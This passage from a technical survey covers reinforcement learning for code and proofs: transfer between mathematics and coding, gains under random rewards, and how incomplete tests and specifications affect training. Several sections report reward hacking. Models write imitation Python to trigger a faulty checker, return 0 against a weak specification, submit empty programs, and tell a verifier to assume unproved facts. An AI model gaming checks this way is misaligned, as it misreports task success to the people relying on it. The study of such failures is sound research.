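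In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) repeated the earlier AceReason training, starting from a stronger 7-billion-parameter model. Training on mathematics alone raised the model's score on LiveCodeBench v5 from 48.8 to 53.5 per cent. They did not separately measure the effect of code training on mathematics.

Two other studies do not fit the pattern. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, mathematics training made both versions of Qwen2.5 worse at coding, lowering the average from 67.5 to 64.2 per cent for the base version and from 72.9 to 67.4 per cent for the instruct version. Code training, by contrast, slightly improved the instruct version's mathematics.

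Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning*, found significant improvements in both directions. Their coding experiments used models with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, which scored 23.5 and 18.3 per cent on AIME 2025 before reinforcement learning, compared with 79.6 for Falcon-H1R. Perhaps any practice at careful reasoning helps a weak model, and code adds little once a model has trained heavily in mathematics. DeepCoder, which started at 50.2 per cent, is consistent with this. But the studies also differ in their data and methods, and none of them trained the same model from several starting levels to test the idea.

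Researchers have suggested several reasons for the asymmetry.

**Unit tests are less reliable than mathematics checkers.** A test suite can reward a wrong program, or reject a correct one because a test is faulty. Gupta and Joshi report that when a rule-based checker accepts a mathematics answer, the answer is correct at least 99 per cent of the time, although such checkers also reject 7 to 14 per cent of correct answers. Errors in the test rewards would explain why the model of Toshniwal and colleagues improved little even at coding when it was trained on code. They don't explain the Falcon-H1R results, where code training raised coding scores by 6.2 points and mathematics training raised mathematics scores by only 3.5. That model clearly learned from its test rewards, but what it learned did not carry over to mathematics.

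**Coding problems contain mathematics.** Many competition coding problems require a mathematical idea before any programming can start, whereas AIME problems require no programming. Chen and colleagues found that mathematics training helped most on coding problems about mathematics, counting and combinatorics. But it also helped on every other topic, so shared subject matter can't fully explain the gains. Liu, Wang and colleagues argue that difficulty mattered more than topic in their experiments. The largest gains were on problems the model could already solve fairly often.

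**Code teaches attention to boundary cases.** The models of Liu, Wang and colleagues handled unusual cases more carefully after reinforcement learning, especially when trained on code. A program that fails on an empty list gets no reward, so training encourages checking such cases. The same habit helps in mathematics, where someone who solves $x^2 = x$ by dividing both sides by $x$ loses the solution $x = 0$. This explanation is the closest to formal correctness, and it would account for transfer from code to mathematics. The evidence is thin, because the researchers read the models' answers but did not count how often the models checked such cases or show that the checks caused the gains.

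**Mathematics training may teach longer reasoning.** In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, most of the coding improvement came when the developers raised the limit on answers from about 8,000 to 16,000 tokens. In the original AceReason experiment, the 7-billion-parameter model's answers grew from about 4,000 to 6,500 tokens at that stage, and its mathematics scores rose sharply. Mathematics training might therefore improve coding partly by teaching the model to use long answers well. If so, the benefit would depend more on how the developers scheduled the training than on its subject.

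### Gains from random rewards

These experiments are hard to interpret mainly because some Qwen models improve at mathematics even when the rewards are random. If a Qwen model gains a few points on MATH-500 after being trained on code, the tests may not have contributed to the gain.

Random rewards should not help on average, since a good answer is as likely to earn a positive advantage as a bad one. Something else in the training must favour the better answers, and it may be *clipping*, a limit on how far a single batch can change the model. GRPO often makes several updates from the same batch. Once a token's probability has risen by, say, 20 per cent, further rewards for it have no effect but penalties still do, and the reverse is true once it has fallen by 20 per cent. Under random rewards, this pushes probabilities that have passed either limit back towards their starting values.

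*Reasoning or Memorization?* explains why the two limits do not always balance. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits at 0.4 and 0.6 and can reach both. A token with a probability of 0.85 would have its upper limit at 1.02, which is impossible, so it can get the upward push after falling but can never rise far enough to get the downward push. Overall, tokens that were already likely become more likely, so the model does more of what it already tended to do.

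Researchers disagree about why this would improve mathematics, and Gupta and Joshi describe three competing accounts:

- **Contamination.** The model saw the test problems and their answers in pretraining, and random rewards make it more likely to recall them.
- **Prior habits.** Qwen models tend to reason in a style that resembles code, which works well for them, and clipping strengthens this habit.
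- **Model strength.** The bias from clipping is too small to teach anything, and the gains come from the model's existing ability. Supporters of this account point to gains in some models outside the Qwen family.

The evidence that test problems leaked is strong. *Reasoning or Memorization?* describes an experiment in which models received only the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 per cent of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6 per cent of the incomplete problems. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. The Qwen model completed 20 per cent of the problems from AIME 2024 but none from AIME 2025.

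It is less certain that leaked problems explain the gains. The researchers trained the same Qwen model on randomly generated arithmetic, which it could not have memorized. Only correct rewards produced steady improvement, as we would expect if leaked problems explained the gains on MATH-500. But long arithmetic also differs from MATH-500 in requiring one mechanical procedure, so a change in the style of reasoning may have less chance to help. The same experiments suggest that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from the model adapting to the prompt format. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored much better without its official chat format, and training largely raised its score with that format to the same level.

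The transfer results are not all equally exposed to this problem:

- The instruct model's gain of 3 points on MATH-500, reported by Li and colleagues, is the most doubtful. It comes from a Qwen2.5 model on a leaked test. The ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model completed 21.2 per cent of the MATH-500 problems word for word. Li and colleagues also made two updates per batch, so clipping could have had an effect.
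- DeepCoder's gain on AIME 2025 is harder to explain by leaked problems, since Qwen2.5 showed little sign of having memorized that contest. But there was no run with random rewards for comparison.
- In the experiment by Toshniwal and colleagues, a memorized answer would make it easier to choose the right solution. If that were the main cause, the gains should shrink on newer contests. With solutions from the 4-billion-parameter model, code training instead added 2.9 points on AIME 2024, 3.3 on AIME 2025 and 5.0 on HMMT 2025.
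- The Falcon-H1R result is the least affected, because the model is not a Qwen model and code training produced no gain that would need explaining.

Clipping probably doesn't explain AceReason's coding gains from mathematics training either. Chen and colleagues made only one update per batch, so no token's probability could reach a clipping limit before the next batch.

None of these transfer studies reports a training run in which the model wrote programs and received random test results. Such a run would be easy to do, since nobody would have to execute the programs. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen, so evidence from other model families is also scarce.

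### Right answers without proofs

All the mathematics results in this section come from problems with a final answer that a computer can check. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and the grader checks only that number. *Reasoning or Memorization?* mentions a Llama model that reached the correct answer to one AIME 2025 problem through faulty reasoning and still got credit. Chen and colleagues removed proof questions from their mathematics training set, so their models had no reinforcement learning on proofs either.

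A model asked for the sum of the first 50 odd numbers could guess the pattern from the first few totals, answer 2,500 and earn the full reward without the induction that a proof in Lean would need. Similarly, a model rewarded for passing tests earns the full reward for a correct loop whether it worked out why the loop is correct or copied it from memory.

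## What models learn from incomplete tests and specifications

A reward for passing tests also goes to some wrong programs. In the background section, `find_from_right` passed both tests, so it would have received the same reward as the correct `find`. The effect on training depends on how often this happens and, even more, on whether the errors in the reward are random.

### How many tests are enough?

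Suppose that a program gives the wrong result on a fraction $e$ of all inputs, and that a tester draws $n$ inputs independently at random. Each test misses the mistake with probability $1-e$, so the program passes all of them with probability

$$(1-e)^n$$

A program that is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs passes 100 independent random tests about 37 per cent of the time. It takes 299 tests to bring that chance below 5 per cent. If a program fails on a small fraction $e$ of inputs, the number needed is about $3/e$, or three million tests for a program that fails on one input in a million.

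Training problems often have few tests. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports an average of 3.1 tests per problem for MBPP. A program that is wrong on a tenth of all inputs passes three random tests 73 per cent of the time.

On hard problems, most of the programs that pass the tests may be wrong, because the model writes many more wrong programs than correct ones. If it writes 100 correct programs and 900 wrong ones, and each wrong one has a 37 per cent chance of passing, about 330 wrong programs pass along with the 100 correct ones. More than three quarters of the rewards then go to wrong programs.

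Programmers choose real tests deliberately, which can greatly reduce the number needed to find a bug. `find_from_right` fails only when the value it searches for occurs more than once. A tester who fills arrays with ten random numbers between one and a million, then searches for one of the ten, needs about 330,000 tests for a 95 per cent chance of exposing the bug. A programmer who thinks of repeated values can expose it with one test, by searching for 5 in `[5,5]`.

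But testers also tend to pick similar inputs. A hundred tests without a repeated value are no better at catching this bug than two. Models have the same tendency. In *CVeDRL*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for writing tests that ran more of a program's branches, but it still mostly tested ordinary cases and missed many boundary conditions. They got more balanced tests by making the reward rise steeply as coverage approached 100 per cent.

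Larger test suites catch errors that the original ones miss. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that expanded the number of tests in HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, 80-fold. Models' measured success rates fell by as much as 28.9 per cent. Tests can also reject correct code. In another study they cite, 61.9 per cent of the tests that models wrote to repair weak suites were defective and rejected the reference solution.

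### Random errors in the reward

Let $a$ be the chance that a wrong program earns the reward (the false-positive rate) and $b$ the chance that a correct program is denied it (the false-negative rate). Assume for now that neither rate depends on which program the model wrote. If a share $p$ of its programs are correct, its average reward is

$$p(1-b) + (1-p)a = a + (1-a-b)\,p$$

As long as $a+b$ is below 1, the multiplier of $p$ is positive, so a version of the model that writes more correct programs still gets a higher average reward. For example, with $a=0.37$ and $b=0$, a version that is right 20 per cent of the time averages 0.50, and one that is right 30 per cent of the time averages 0.56. The errors only shrink the difference. If $a+b$ equals 1, all versions get the same average reward, and if it is above 1, the worse version gets more.

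In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) extended this argument to GRPO, the training method described in the previous section. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the constant $a$. The average advantage of a correct program over a wrong one is then $(1-a-b)/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. They predicted that random errors would slow learning but not change the final result if $a+b$ is below 1. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write Python with artificial errors in the rewards, the model improved when $a+b$ was below 1 and got worse when it was above 1.

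In practice, training stops before a model that learns slowly has caught up. Gupta and Joshi report that when $a+b$ was 0.7 in that experiment, the model's final score was 16.0 if most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6 if most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for accurate rewards.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, 2026) measured how much random error a larger model could tolerate. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 MBPP problems. For each problem, there was a fixed probability $r$ that they reversed every test result for all 16 of the model's answers. Both error rates were therefore $r$, and the multiplier in the formula was $1-2r$. They evaluated the model on 90 other problems, using accurate test results.

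Late in training, the average score was within 1 percentage point of the error-free score of 0.890 at every tested error rate up to 20 per cent, and about 2 points below it at 30 per cent. Peak scores fell by 8 points at 40 per cent and by 30 points at 50 per cent. This fits the formula well, since the multiplier is still 0.4 at 30 per cent but reaches zero at 50. But the estimates are rough. At 20 per cent, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

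Even with half of the results reversed, the model's score peaked at 0.60, up from 0.49 before training. One likely reason is that the penalty for not putting the program in a code block was always applied correctly, so the model could still learn the format. Learning the format probably also produced some of the improvement under accurate rewards.

The formula leaves out how errors are grouped. Plesner and colleagues reversed 10 per cent of results, either for single answers or for whole groups of 16 answers. The peak score was 0.864 with single answers reversed, 0.891 with whole groups reversed and 0.900 without errors, though the single-answer score comes from only two training runs. Both kinds of error give the same average reward. But reversing a whole group only changes the sign of every advantage, whereas reversing single answers mixes correct and reversed results, which distorts the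 comparisons within the group.

Gupta and Joshi compared 58 studies and also conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, with exceptions. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were reversed on 30 per cent of questions, although the formula predicts that it should still have learned. Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0 per cent on MATH-500 with rewards reversed on 40 per cent of questions, compared with 75.9 per cent without errors. This is weak evidence that it tolerates errors, because some Qwen models improve on MATH-500 even with random rewards.

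### When the same wrong programs always pass

With a fixed set of tests, luck plays no part: `find_from_right` passes the two original tests every time. The false-positive rate therefore depends on which wrong programs the model tends to write, and the derivation no longer holds. Here are two imaginary models, with the share of each program they write:

| Program | Passes both tests | Model A | Model B |
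|---|---|---|---|
| `find` | yes | 60% | 10% |
| `find_from_right` | yes | 0% | 80% |
| Always returns the length | no | 40% | 10% |
| **Average reward** | | **0.6** | **0.9** |

Model A is right six times as often as model B but receives less reward. The false-positive rate $a$ is 0 for model A and 0.89 for model B, and the false-negative rate $b$ is 0 for both, so $a+b$ is below 1 for both. The order is reversed because $a$ differs between the models, and the derivation requires it to be the same.

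Training wouldn't necessarily turn model A into model B, since `find` and `find_from_right` earn equal rewards. But Rad and colleagues' analysis suggests that, among several kinds of correct answer, the one most common at the start of training gradually displaces the others. The same mathematics should apply to a wrong answer that always passes the tests, so a common mistake could displace a rarer correct program.

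The damage can be much worse if one trick works on every problem. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, with deliberate faults in the checker. The checker in one run rewarded any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to write imitation Python followed by an invented output. According to Gupta and Joshi, its accuracy ended at 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent under accurate rewards. When the rewarded word was "Certainly", accuracy stopped rising at 64.3 per cent, because the model could open with that word and still do the sum. The imitation Python had replaced its working.

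A third fault was accepting nearly correct answers. By about step 50, almost every wrong answer earned the reward, which left no differences in reward to compare within a group, and the model stopped improving. Egashira and colleagues also found that a checker with very few false positives at the start of training could still cause a complete collapse, because the model learned to produce the answers that the checker wrongly accepted.

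Ordinary gaps in test suites seem less harmful, at least for small models. Zhang trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on the same 250 MBPP problems, rewarding one for passing the original tests and the other for passing extra tests, which averaged 105.4 per problem. Zhang fixed the main analysis in advance and ran each version five times.

The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points, but on held-out problems, scored with the extra tests, the two versions differed by only 0.2 points. An audit of all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests found that about 48 per cent were wrong, while the others failed because of problems with the extra tests. The share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow over the 400 training steps, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. Two other small models gave similar results.

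Perhaps the gaps did little harm because they differed from problem to problem. One suite might omit repeated values and another negative numbers, so no single habit would exploit them all, unlike the word "python". Zhang's experiment does not rule out that a larger model, or one trained for longer, would find a more general exploit.

Plesner and colleagues saw signs of this when they replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's peak score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the peak was 0.704, and the model's real score then fell while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. They ran each version only once, so they could not establish which of the judge's errors were responsible.

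### When the model can see the tests

Models also change their programs to fit tests that appear in the prompt. In *Artificial or Just Artful?*, Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025) gave five models 148 hard programming tasks, with and without the tests used for scoring. The models solved between 15.5 and 24.4 per cent of the tasks on the first attempt without the tests, and between 37.2 and 54.7 per cent when shown all of them. Telling the models not to use the tests made little difference.

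Some of this is what a good programmer would do, because the tests contained details that the descriptions left out. One task asked for data from "a given URL or local file". The models wrote code that expected an ordinary file path when they weren't given the tests, and code that handled only the `file://` form used in the tests when they were. In other tasks, the models copied fragments of the tests into their programs, sometimes introducing mistakes, or wrote code that would be harder to reuse.

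This experiment didn't change the models' parameters, so it shows what models do when they can see tests, not what they learn from being rewarded for passing them. Ben Sghaier and colleagues also saw no overfitting to weak tests, though they note that the tests in this set are unusually precise.

### Specifications can be incomplete too

A program verifier covers every permitted input, but the specification can still omit something important, as the linear search specification would without its third postcondition. Further proofs cannot reveal the omission, because the verifier will always accept wrong programs that satisfy the incomplete specification.

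Models easily write specifications with gaps. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) gives the example of a check that a list's length is at least 0, which is true of every list. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) describes specifications for programming problems that accepted wrong answers, such as a rectangle that was not the best one, or rejected correct ones. The problem also affects published collections. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five sets of formal problems in Lean that reported 4,833 findings, including statements that have no real content or are impossible to prove.

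In the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on such specifications, using 618 programming tasks translated into Dafny. The model received each task's specification and had to write the program. It earned a reward of 1 if the verifier accepted the program, 0.1 if the program compiled but failed verification, and 0 otherwise.

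The average reward on 265 held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581, then fell to 0.539 by the end of training. A program that only compiled earned 0.1, so the peak means the verifier accepted between 53 and 58 per cent of programs.

Tan then read the model's answers to five held-out tasks, logged throughout training. One task had a long description, but its only postcondition was `result >= 0`. The model returned 0, which the verifier accepted. In another task, the model had to calculate the remaining area of a farm, and the specification included a function that already did so:

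```
function RemainingFarmArea(a: int, b: int): int
{
    a * b - a - b + 1
}
```

The model simply called this function. Tan treats both cases as exploiting the specification, but only the first program is wrong for the intended task. The second gives the right answer, though writing it takes almost no reasoning.

Tan, like Ma and colleagues, gave the model no reward if it changed the preconditions or postconditions, but this couldn't help when the original specification was weak. With only five tasks logged, it is unclear how much of the overall gain came from weak specifications.

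For a second run, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate a wider set of 2,334 tasks on difficulty, how well the specification matched the description, and how much of the solution the specification revealed. Filtering by these ratings left 1,149 tasks. The held-out reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247, then fell to 0.097 by the end of training. The training reward fell too, so overfitting does not explain the decline. The task sources and required output format had also changed, so better specifications are not the only cause of the lower scores.

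Tan's abstract describes the final score of 0.097 as a verified pass rate of 9.7 per cent, but the true rate may be lower. The average reward would also have been 0.097 if 97 per cent of the programs had compiled and the verifier had accepted none. At the peak reward of 0.247, the verifier must have accepted at least 16 per cent of the programs.

In a third experiment, the model could see the verifier's messages and had up to four attempts at each task. The share of held-out tasks solved rose from 5.4 per cent to a peak of 32.5 per cent and ended at 31.1 per cent. This result is not directly comparable with the second run's 9.7 per cent, because Tan also switched to a 30-billion-parameter model and changed the reward and the training setup. Some of the gain came from learning the required format, as about 70 per cent of the model's outputs had formatting errors at the start and only 1 or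 2 per cent did at the end.

The model also learned little about repairing proofs. Of 90 successful held-out runs in the logs, 87 succeeded on the first attempt. In more than half of the training runs whose first attempt failed, later attempts collapsed into empty or nearly empty answers. One of the rare successful repairs was the kind Tan hoped for. The task was to find the largest value in an array, and the first loop invariant was too weak for the proof. On the fourth attempt, the model added an invariant stating the two facts the proof needed: that the current maximum occurs in the part of the array already examined, and that no value there is larger.

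### The relation that earns the reward

This matters for the argument that loop invariants could teach a model some mathematics. Proving that `find` returns the first match requires an invariant about every position already passed, but proving that 0 is at least 0 requires no invariant or loop. A weak specification can remove the need for the reasoning that was supposed to transfer, while the model still receives the full reward. The model learns how programs relate to the tests or specification as written, which may not match what the developers intended.

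Reinforcement learning may also make models more likely to exploit such gaps in other tasks. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares four pairs of open models, where only one model in each pair had reinforcement learning for reasoning. The training made models exploit flaws in a task's setup 32 to 170 per cent more often.

Held-out tasks from the same collection won't expose the problem if their specifications have the same gaps, which is why Tan's held-out reward could rise so far. Zhang avoided this by scoring both versions of the model on a much larger set of tests than the original. Researchers using verifier rewards could do something similar before training by writing a few deliberately wrong programs for each task, such as one that always returns 0, and repairing or removing any specification that accepts any of them.

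## Training with specifications and a program verifier

To compute a *verifier reward*, a program verifier tries to prove that the model's code meets a specification, instead of running the code on tests. Models trained with this reward learn to write many more programs that a verifier accepts, and one model also improved in a programming language absent from its training. It is unclear whether verifier rewards teach more about correctness than test rewards do. A limited search found no experiment that trained copies of the same model on the same tasks, one with each reward.

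### From a program to proof obligations

Dafny translates a program and its specification into a simpler language, Boogie, which generates the proof obligations for the solver (Yan, Che and colleagues, *Re:Form*, 2025).

The hints that the solver needs are called *proof annotations*. Besides loop invariants, they include assertions, which state a fact that should hold at one point in the program. For the linear search from the background section, the obligations are:

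- Both loop invariants hold before the loop, and each pass preserves them.
- All three postconditions hold at both places where the program can end, which are the early return and the end of the loop.
- The position `i` is inside the array whenever the program reads `a[i]`.
- The loop eventually stops.

A program that calls another program must also meet its preconditions at each call.

If $n$ is the array's length, the obligation that a pass preserves the second invariant is roughly

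$$0\le i<n \,\wedge\, \forall k\,(0\le k<i \Rightarrow a[k]\ne x) \,\wedge\, a[i]\ne x \;\Rightarrow\; \forall k\,(0\le k<i+1 \Rightarrow a[k]\ne x)$$

The formula contains no loop. Since $i$ can be any position and $a$ can be any array, one proof covers every pass through every array. The solver does this proof, which is the inductive step, and the model only has to find the invariant. Training with a verifier therefore gives the model less practice at induction than it might seem.

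After the loop, the verifier can assume only that the invariants hold and that the loop condition is false. Without the second invariant, it cannot rule out a state where `a` is `[5]`, `x` is 5 and `i` is 1, which would break the third postcondition. The program never reaches that state because it returns 0 first.

### What the error messages contain

When a proof fails, Dafny reports the kind of obligation and the line, but not the missing annotation. Ma and colleagues print a log in which a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model works from such messages. The program sets `b` to true if a value occurs exactly once in an array, using a loop that counts occurrences. The model had to supply the annotations, and it took four attempts:

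1. It claimed that the count never exceeds 1, which is false if the value occurs twice. Dafny reported that the loop might not maintain this invariant, and that a postcondition failed.
2. It replaced the false invariant with a true one, that `b` is true exactly when the count is 1. Only the postcondition still failed.
3. It asserted, after the loop, that the count covers the whole array. The postcondition error disappeared, but Dafny could not prove the new assertion.
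4. It added the assertion that the first `i` elements are the whole array once `i` equals the length. Dafny accepted the program.

The third attempt only moved the gap in the proof, because Dafny treats an assertion as true in the code that follows, even if it failed to prove it. This was still useful because the new message showed which fact the solver lacked.

### Partial credit for partial proofs

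Ma and colleagues reward the share of obligations that the model has proved, whereas a pass-or-fail reward would count the first three attempts equally as failures. They use two tasks. In *code generation*, the model gets a specification and writes the program with its annotations. In *annotation repair*, it gets a correct program without annotations and has to restore the proof.

For each task, the system first counts the open obligations of each kind. Let $N_c$ be the count for kind $c$, and let $e_c$ be the number of failures of that kind in a submission. The share proved is $r_c = \max(0, N_c-e_c)/N_c$, and the *obligation ratio* is the weighted average over the kinds that occur in the task:

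$$\Omega = \frac{\sum_c w_c r_c}{\sum_c w_c}$$

In code generation, postconditions have a weight of 1, preconditions and safety checks 0.5, and invariants and termination 0.25. In annotation repair, invariants have a weight of 1, postconditions 0.5, and the rest 0.25. Because the counts are fixed in advance, the model gets no extra reward for adding a trivial invariant such as `true`.

Annotation repair also uses *hidden probes*, which are facts from a reference proof that the model never sees. The system inserts each probe into the submission as an assertion and checks whether the model's own annotations are enough to prove it. Inserting the probes as loop invariants would not work, because the verifier may assume an invariant holds at the start of an iteration when checking that the iteration preserves it, which would let a probe be used in its own proof.

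The scores in the log fit a task with one postcondition and two obligations that count as invariants. After the first attempt, the postcondition and one of the other two were unproved:

$$\Omega = \frac{0.5\times 0 + 1\times \tfrac12}{0.5+1} = 0.33$$

The ratio then rose to 0.67 and, on the third attempt, to 1, although Dafny had not yet accepted the program.

The obligation ratio measures how much of the proof is complete, which can differ from how close the program is to being correct. Suppose the ratio for the linear search counts only the three postconditions. A program that always returns the array's length satisfies the first two and scores 2/3. The correct `find` without its second invariant also leaves the third postcondition unproved, so it scores no higher.

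A large bonus for complete proofs reduces this problem. The score starts at $\Omega$, gains 2 if the verifier accepts an honest program, loses 1 if the model altered the specification, and loses 3 if the model told the verifier to accept something without proof. Altering the specification also forfeits the bonus.

| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof, specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
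| Honest but incomplete proof | 0 to 1 |
| Accepted by the verifier, but specification altered | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| Something assumed that needed proof | −2 or less |

The model sometimes tried to cheat. In one log, it submitted an essentially empty program, which Dafny accepted because there was nothing left to prove, but the check on the specification gave it a score of −0.6. In another, the specification was impossible to satisfy, so the model instructed the verifier to assume the missing fact. After the penalty, it generated reasoning about whether a differently worded assumption would pass the check. Early in training on Dafny programs, between 10 and 45 per cent of submissions failed these checks, depending on the model's size. The share later fell to nearly zero for the largest model.

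The model has up to 20 turns per task, in which it can call the verifier, run the program or submit an answer. Its score is that of its best submission, minus small deductions for wasted turns. Training compares the scores of several attempts at the same task, using the group-relative advantage described earlier.

For code generation, the researchers add a *frozen proof specialist*, a second model that they trained on annotation repair and then stopped updating. The specialist rewrites the annotations in each submission but doesn't change the program. The system scores both the original and the rewritten version and keeps the higher score, so a bad rewrite can't lower it.

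### Results on Dafny programs

The main experiment used DafnyBench, which Loughridge, Sun and colleagues introduced in *DafnyBench* (2024). Its 782 programs come mostly from GitHub, with others from textbook examples and translated MBPP problems. These are the 35-billion-parameter model's scores on held-out tasks, in per cent:

| Training | Annotation repair | Code generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4 | 66.1 |
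| Fine-tuning on reference proofs | 60.9 | 53.2 |
| Pass-or-fail verifier reward | 75.2 | 71.0 |
| Full reward | 76.7 | 93.5 |

In code generation, the model trained with the full reward solved 116 of 124 held-out tasks, and the model trained with the pass-or-fail reward solved 88. The difference is too large to be due to chance, although each figure is the best of many evaluations on those tasks.

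Ma and colleagues attribute the gap to the pass-or-fail reward, which gives no signal when every run at a task fails. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the model started at about the same level on both tasks, yet partial credit led to only two more solved programs in annotation repair.

The low score for fine-tuning is also hard to interpret. The researchers trained that model to write a finished proof in a single turn and then tested it on working with a verifier over many turns. The result shows that imitating finished proofs prepares a model poorly for repairing failed ones, but it is weaker evidence of whether the model learned anything from the finished proofs.

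Two models working together achieved the 93.5 per cent. Without the specialist, code generation reached 88.7 per cent, or six fewer programs. Smaller Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, gained between 8 and 13 points in code generation, but none scored above 53.3 per cent.

Surprisingly, the largest model did better at writing a program and its proof than at annotation repair, where the program was already correct and only had to be proved. Perhaps it wrote programs that were easy to prove, whereas in annotation repair it had to prove someone else's code. Writing easily proved programs would be a useful skill, but it differs from being able to prove any correct program. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95.4 per cent on annotation repair without this training.

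Another reason to interpret low scores on annotation repair cautiously is that, according to *DafnyBench*, 208 of the 782 programs verify without any hints. If the held-out tasks are typical, a model could solve about a quarter of them by returning the program unchanged. The smallest Qwen3 model scored 10.5 per cent before training and 22.6 per cent after, so it may have improved largely by no longer breaking programs that already verified.

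Better tools can also raise scores without changing the model. Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche report in *DafnyPro* (2026) that two Claude Sonnet models wrote successful annotations for more than 85 per cent of DafnyBench programs when a system checked their edits, pruned annotations and supplied extra hints. They also repaired 70 of the benchmark's stripped programs, which had not compiled.

### Specifications for real software

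Ma and colleagues also trained the largest model on a harder collection from *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026). The collection contains 500 real problems in Python projects, each with a formal specification of the correct behaviour. In one problem, a plotting program cut off part of a histogram. The specification requires the plot's bounds to contain every point and touch the outermost point on each side.

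Proving a whole project correct would be impractical, so each task covers only the new or changed code. *Axioms*, statements that the verifier accepts without proof, describe the unchanged functions that this code calls. The researchers tested the axioms by running the real functions on many inputs, so this part of the guarantee still depends on testing.

The trained model's score rose from 56.3 to 100 per cent in code generation and from 3.1 to 68.8 per cent in annotation repair. The repair result is the best evidence that partial credit helps when almost every attempt fails, though there was no run with pass-or-fail rewards for comparison. The perfect score in code generation may rest on fewer tasks than the paper states. The paper reports 109 held-out tasks for code generation and 58 for repair, but no whole number of successes out of 109 gives 56.3 per cent, and none out of 58 gives 3.1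 or 68.8 per cent. All three percentages are possible with a set of 32 tasks.

### Reasoning about correctness or working with a verifier?

To test transfer, Ma and colleagues used three sets of verified programs based on HumanEval. They tested the DafnyBench-trained model on the Dafny and Verus sets, and the SWE-Proof-trained model on the set for Nagini, the Python verifier used in its training. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if training had no effect.

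| Verifier and task | Before (%) | After (%) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny, annotation repair | 54.5 | 70.0 | 0.018 |
| Dafny, code generation | 67.9 | 92.4 | below 0.001 |
| Nagini, annotation repair | 23.1 | 36.4 | 0.070 |
| Nagini, code generation | 40.7 | 54.4 | 0.063 |
| Verus, annotation repair | 9.5 | 13.1 | 0.46 |
| Verus, code generation | 17.2 | 36.6 | 0.003 |

Only the Verus results test transfer to a new verifier and a new programming language, Rust. The number of solved tasks rose from 16 to 34 out of 93 in code generation and from 8 to 11 out of 84 in annotation repair, though the second gain could easily be chance. That weaker result is on the task that tests proof more directly, since the program is already correct and the model has to find the facts that explain why.

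Some of the gains came from better use of the environment. Before training, the model submitted nothing in 2 to 13 per cent of runs, depending on the test, and afterwards it always submitted something. But this can't explain most of the Verus gain in code generation, where only 2.2 per cent of the earlier runs had no submission. There, the model became worse at following the format in an unfamiliar language, and the share of turns without a valid action rose from 51.0 to 70.4 per cent. It still solved twice as many tasks, so it probably learned something that carries over from Dafny to Rust.

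The DafnyBench training records point more towards persistence, at least in annotation repair. Between the first and last quarters of training, the share of runs whose first submission verified fell from 46.8 to 42.9 per cent. Among runs whose first submission failed, the share that recovered rose from 42.9 to 47.2 per cent. These figures imply that the model solved about 70 per cent of tasks in both periods. The reported rise from 67.4 to 76.7 per cent compares the start of training with the single best evaluation.

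In code generation, the success rate for first submissions rose from 52.8 to 66.9 per cent, and the recovery rate rose from 38.2 to 53.7 per cent. Even a successful first submission may not show that the model understood the program unaided, because the model could call the verifier before submitting.

The model in Tan's multi-turn experiment, by contrast, hardly learned to repair proofs. One possible reason is that the reward shrank by a quarter with each extra attempt, so a success on the fourth attempt earned only $0.75^3 = 0.42$. The model also saw only its latest failed program and that program's errors. In the later experiment, a late success earned almost as much as an early one, and the model could see the whole conversation. The two projects also differed in their models and tasks, so this explanation is a guess.

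Ma and colleagues suggest that their model learned "a way of working with a verifier", which fits the evidence better than the idea that it learned to reason about correctness in general. A direct test would be to give the trained model a single attempt without a verifier. Another would be to measure its input-output prediction, since a model that understood programs better should predict their results better. The researchers report neither test, and they did not evaluate the model on mathematics.

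### A model that proposes its own specifications

Verified programs are scarce, which limits this kind of training. Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Propose, Solve, Verify*, had a model generate new specifications, much as Absolute Zero generates its own programs. They used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model and the Verus verifier. Each round has four steps:

1. The model writes ten programs, with proofs, for every specification in the collection.
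2. Verus checks them, and the system keeps at most one accepted program per specification.
3. The researchers fine-tune the original model on the accepted programs.
4. A proposer model sees some specifications, labelled by how often the solver succeeded, and writes new ones at a requested difficulty. The system discards duplicates and invalid specifications and adds the rest to the collection.

The model learns only from accepted programs, which amounts to a simple pass-or-fail reward. Wilf and colleagues avoided GRPO because it would penalize correct programs that the verifier rejected.

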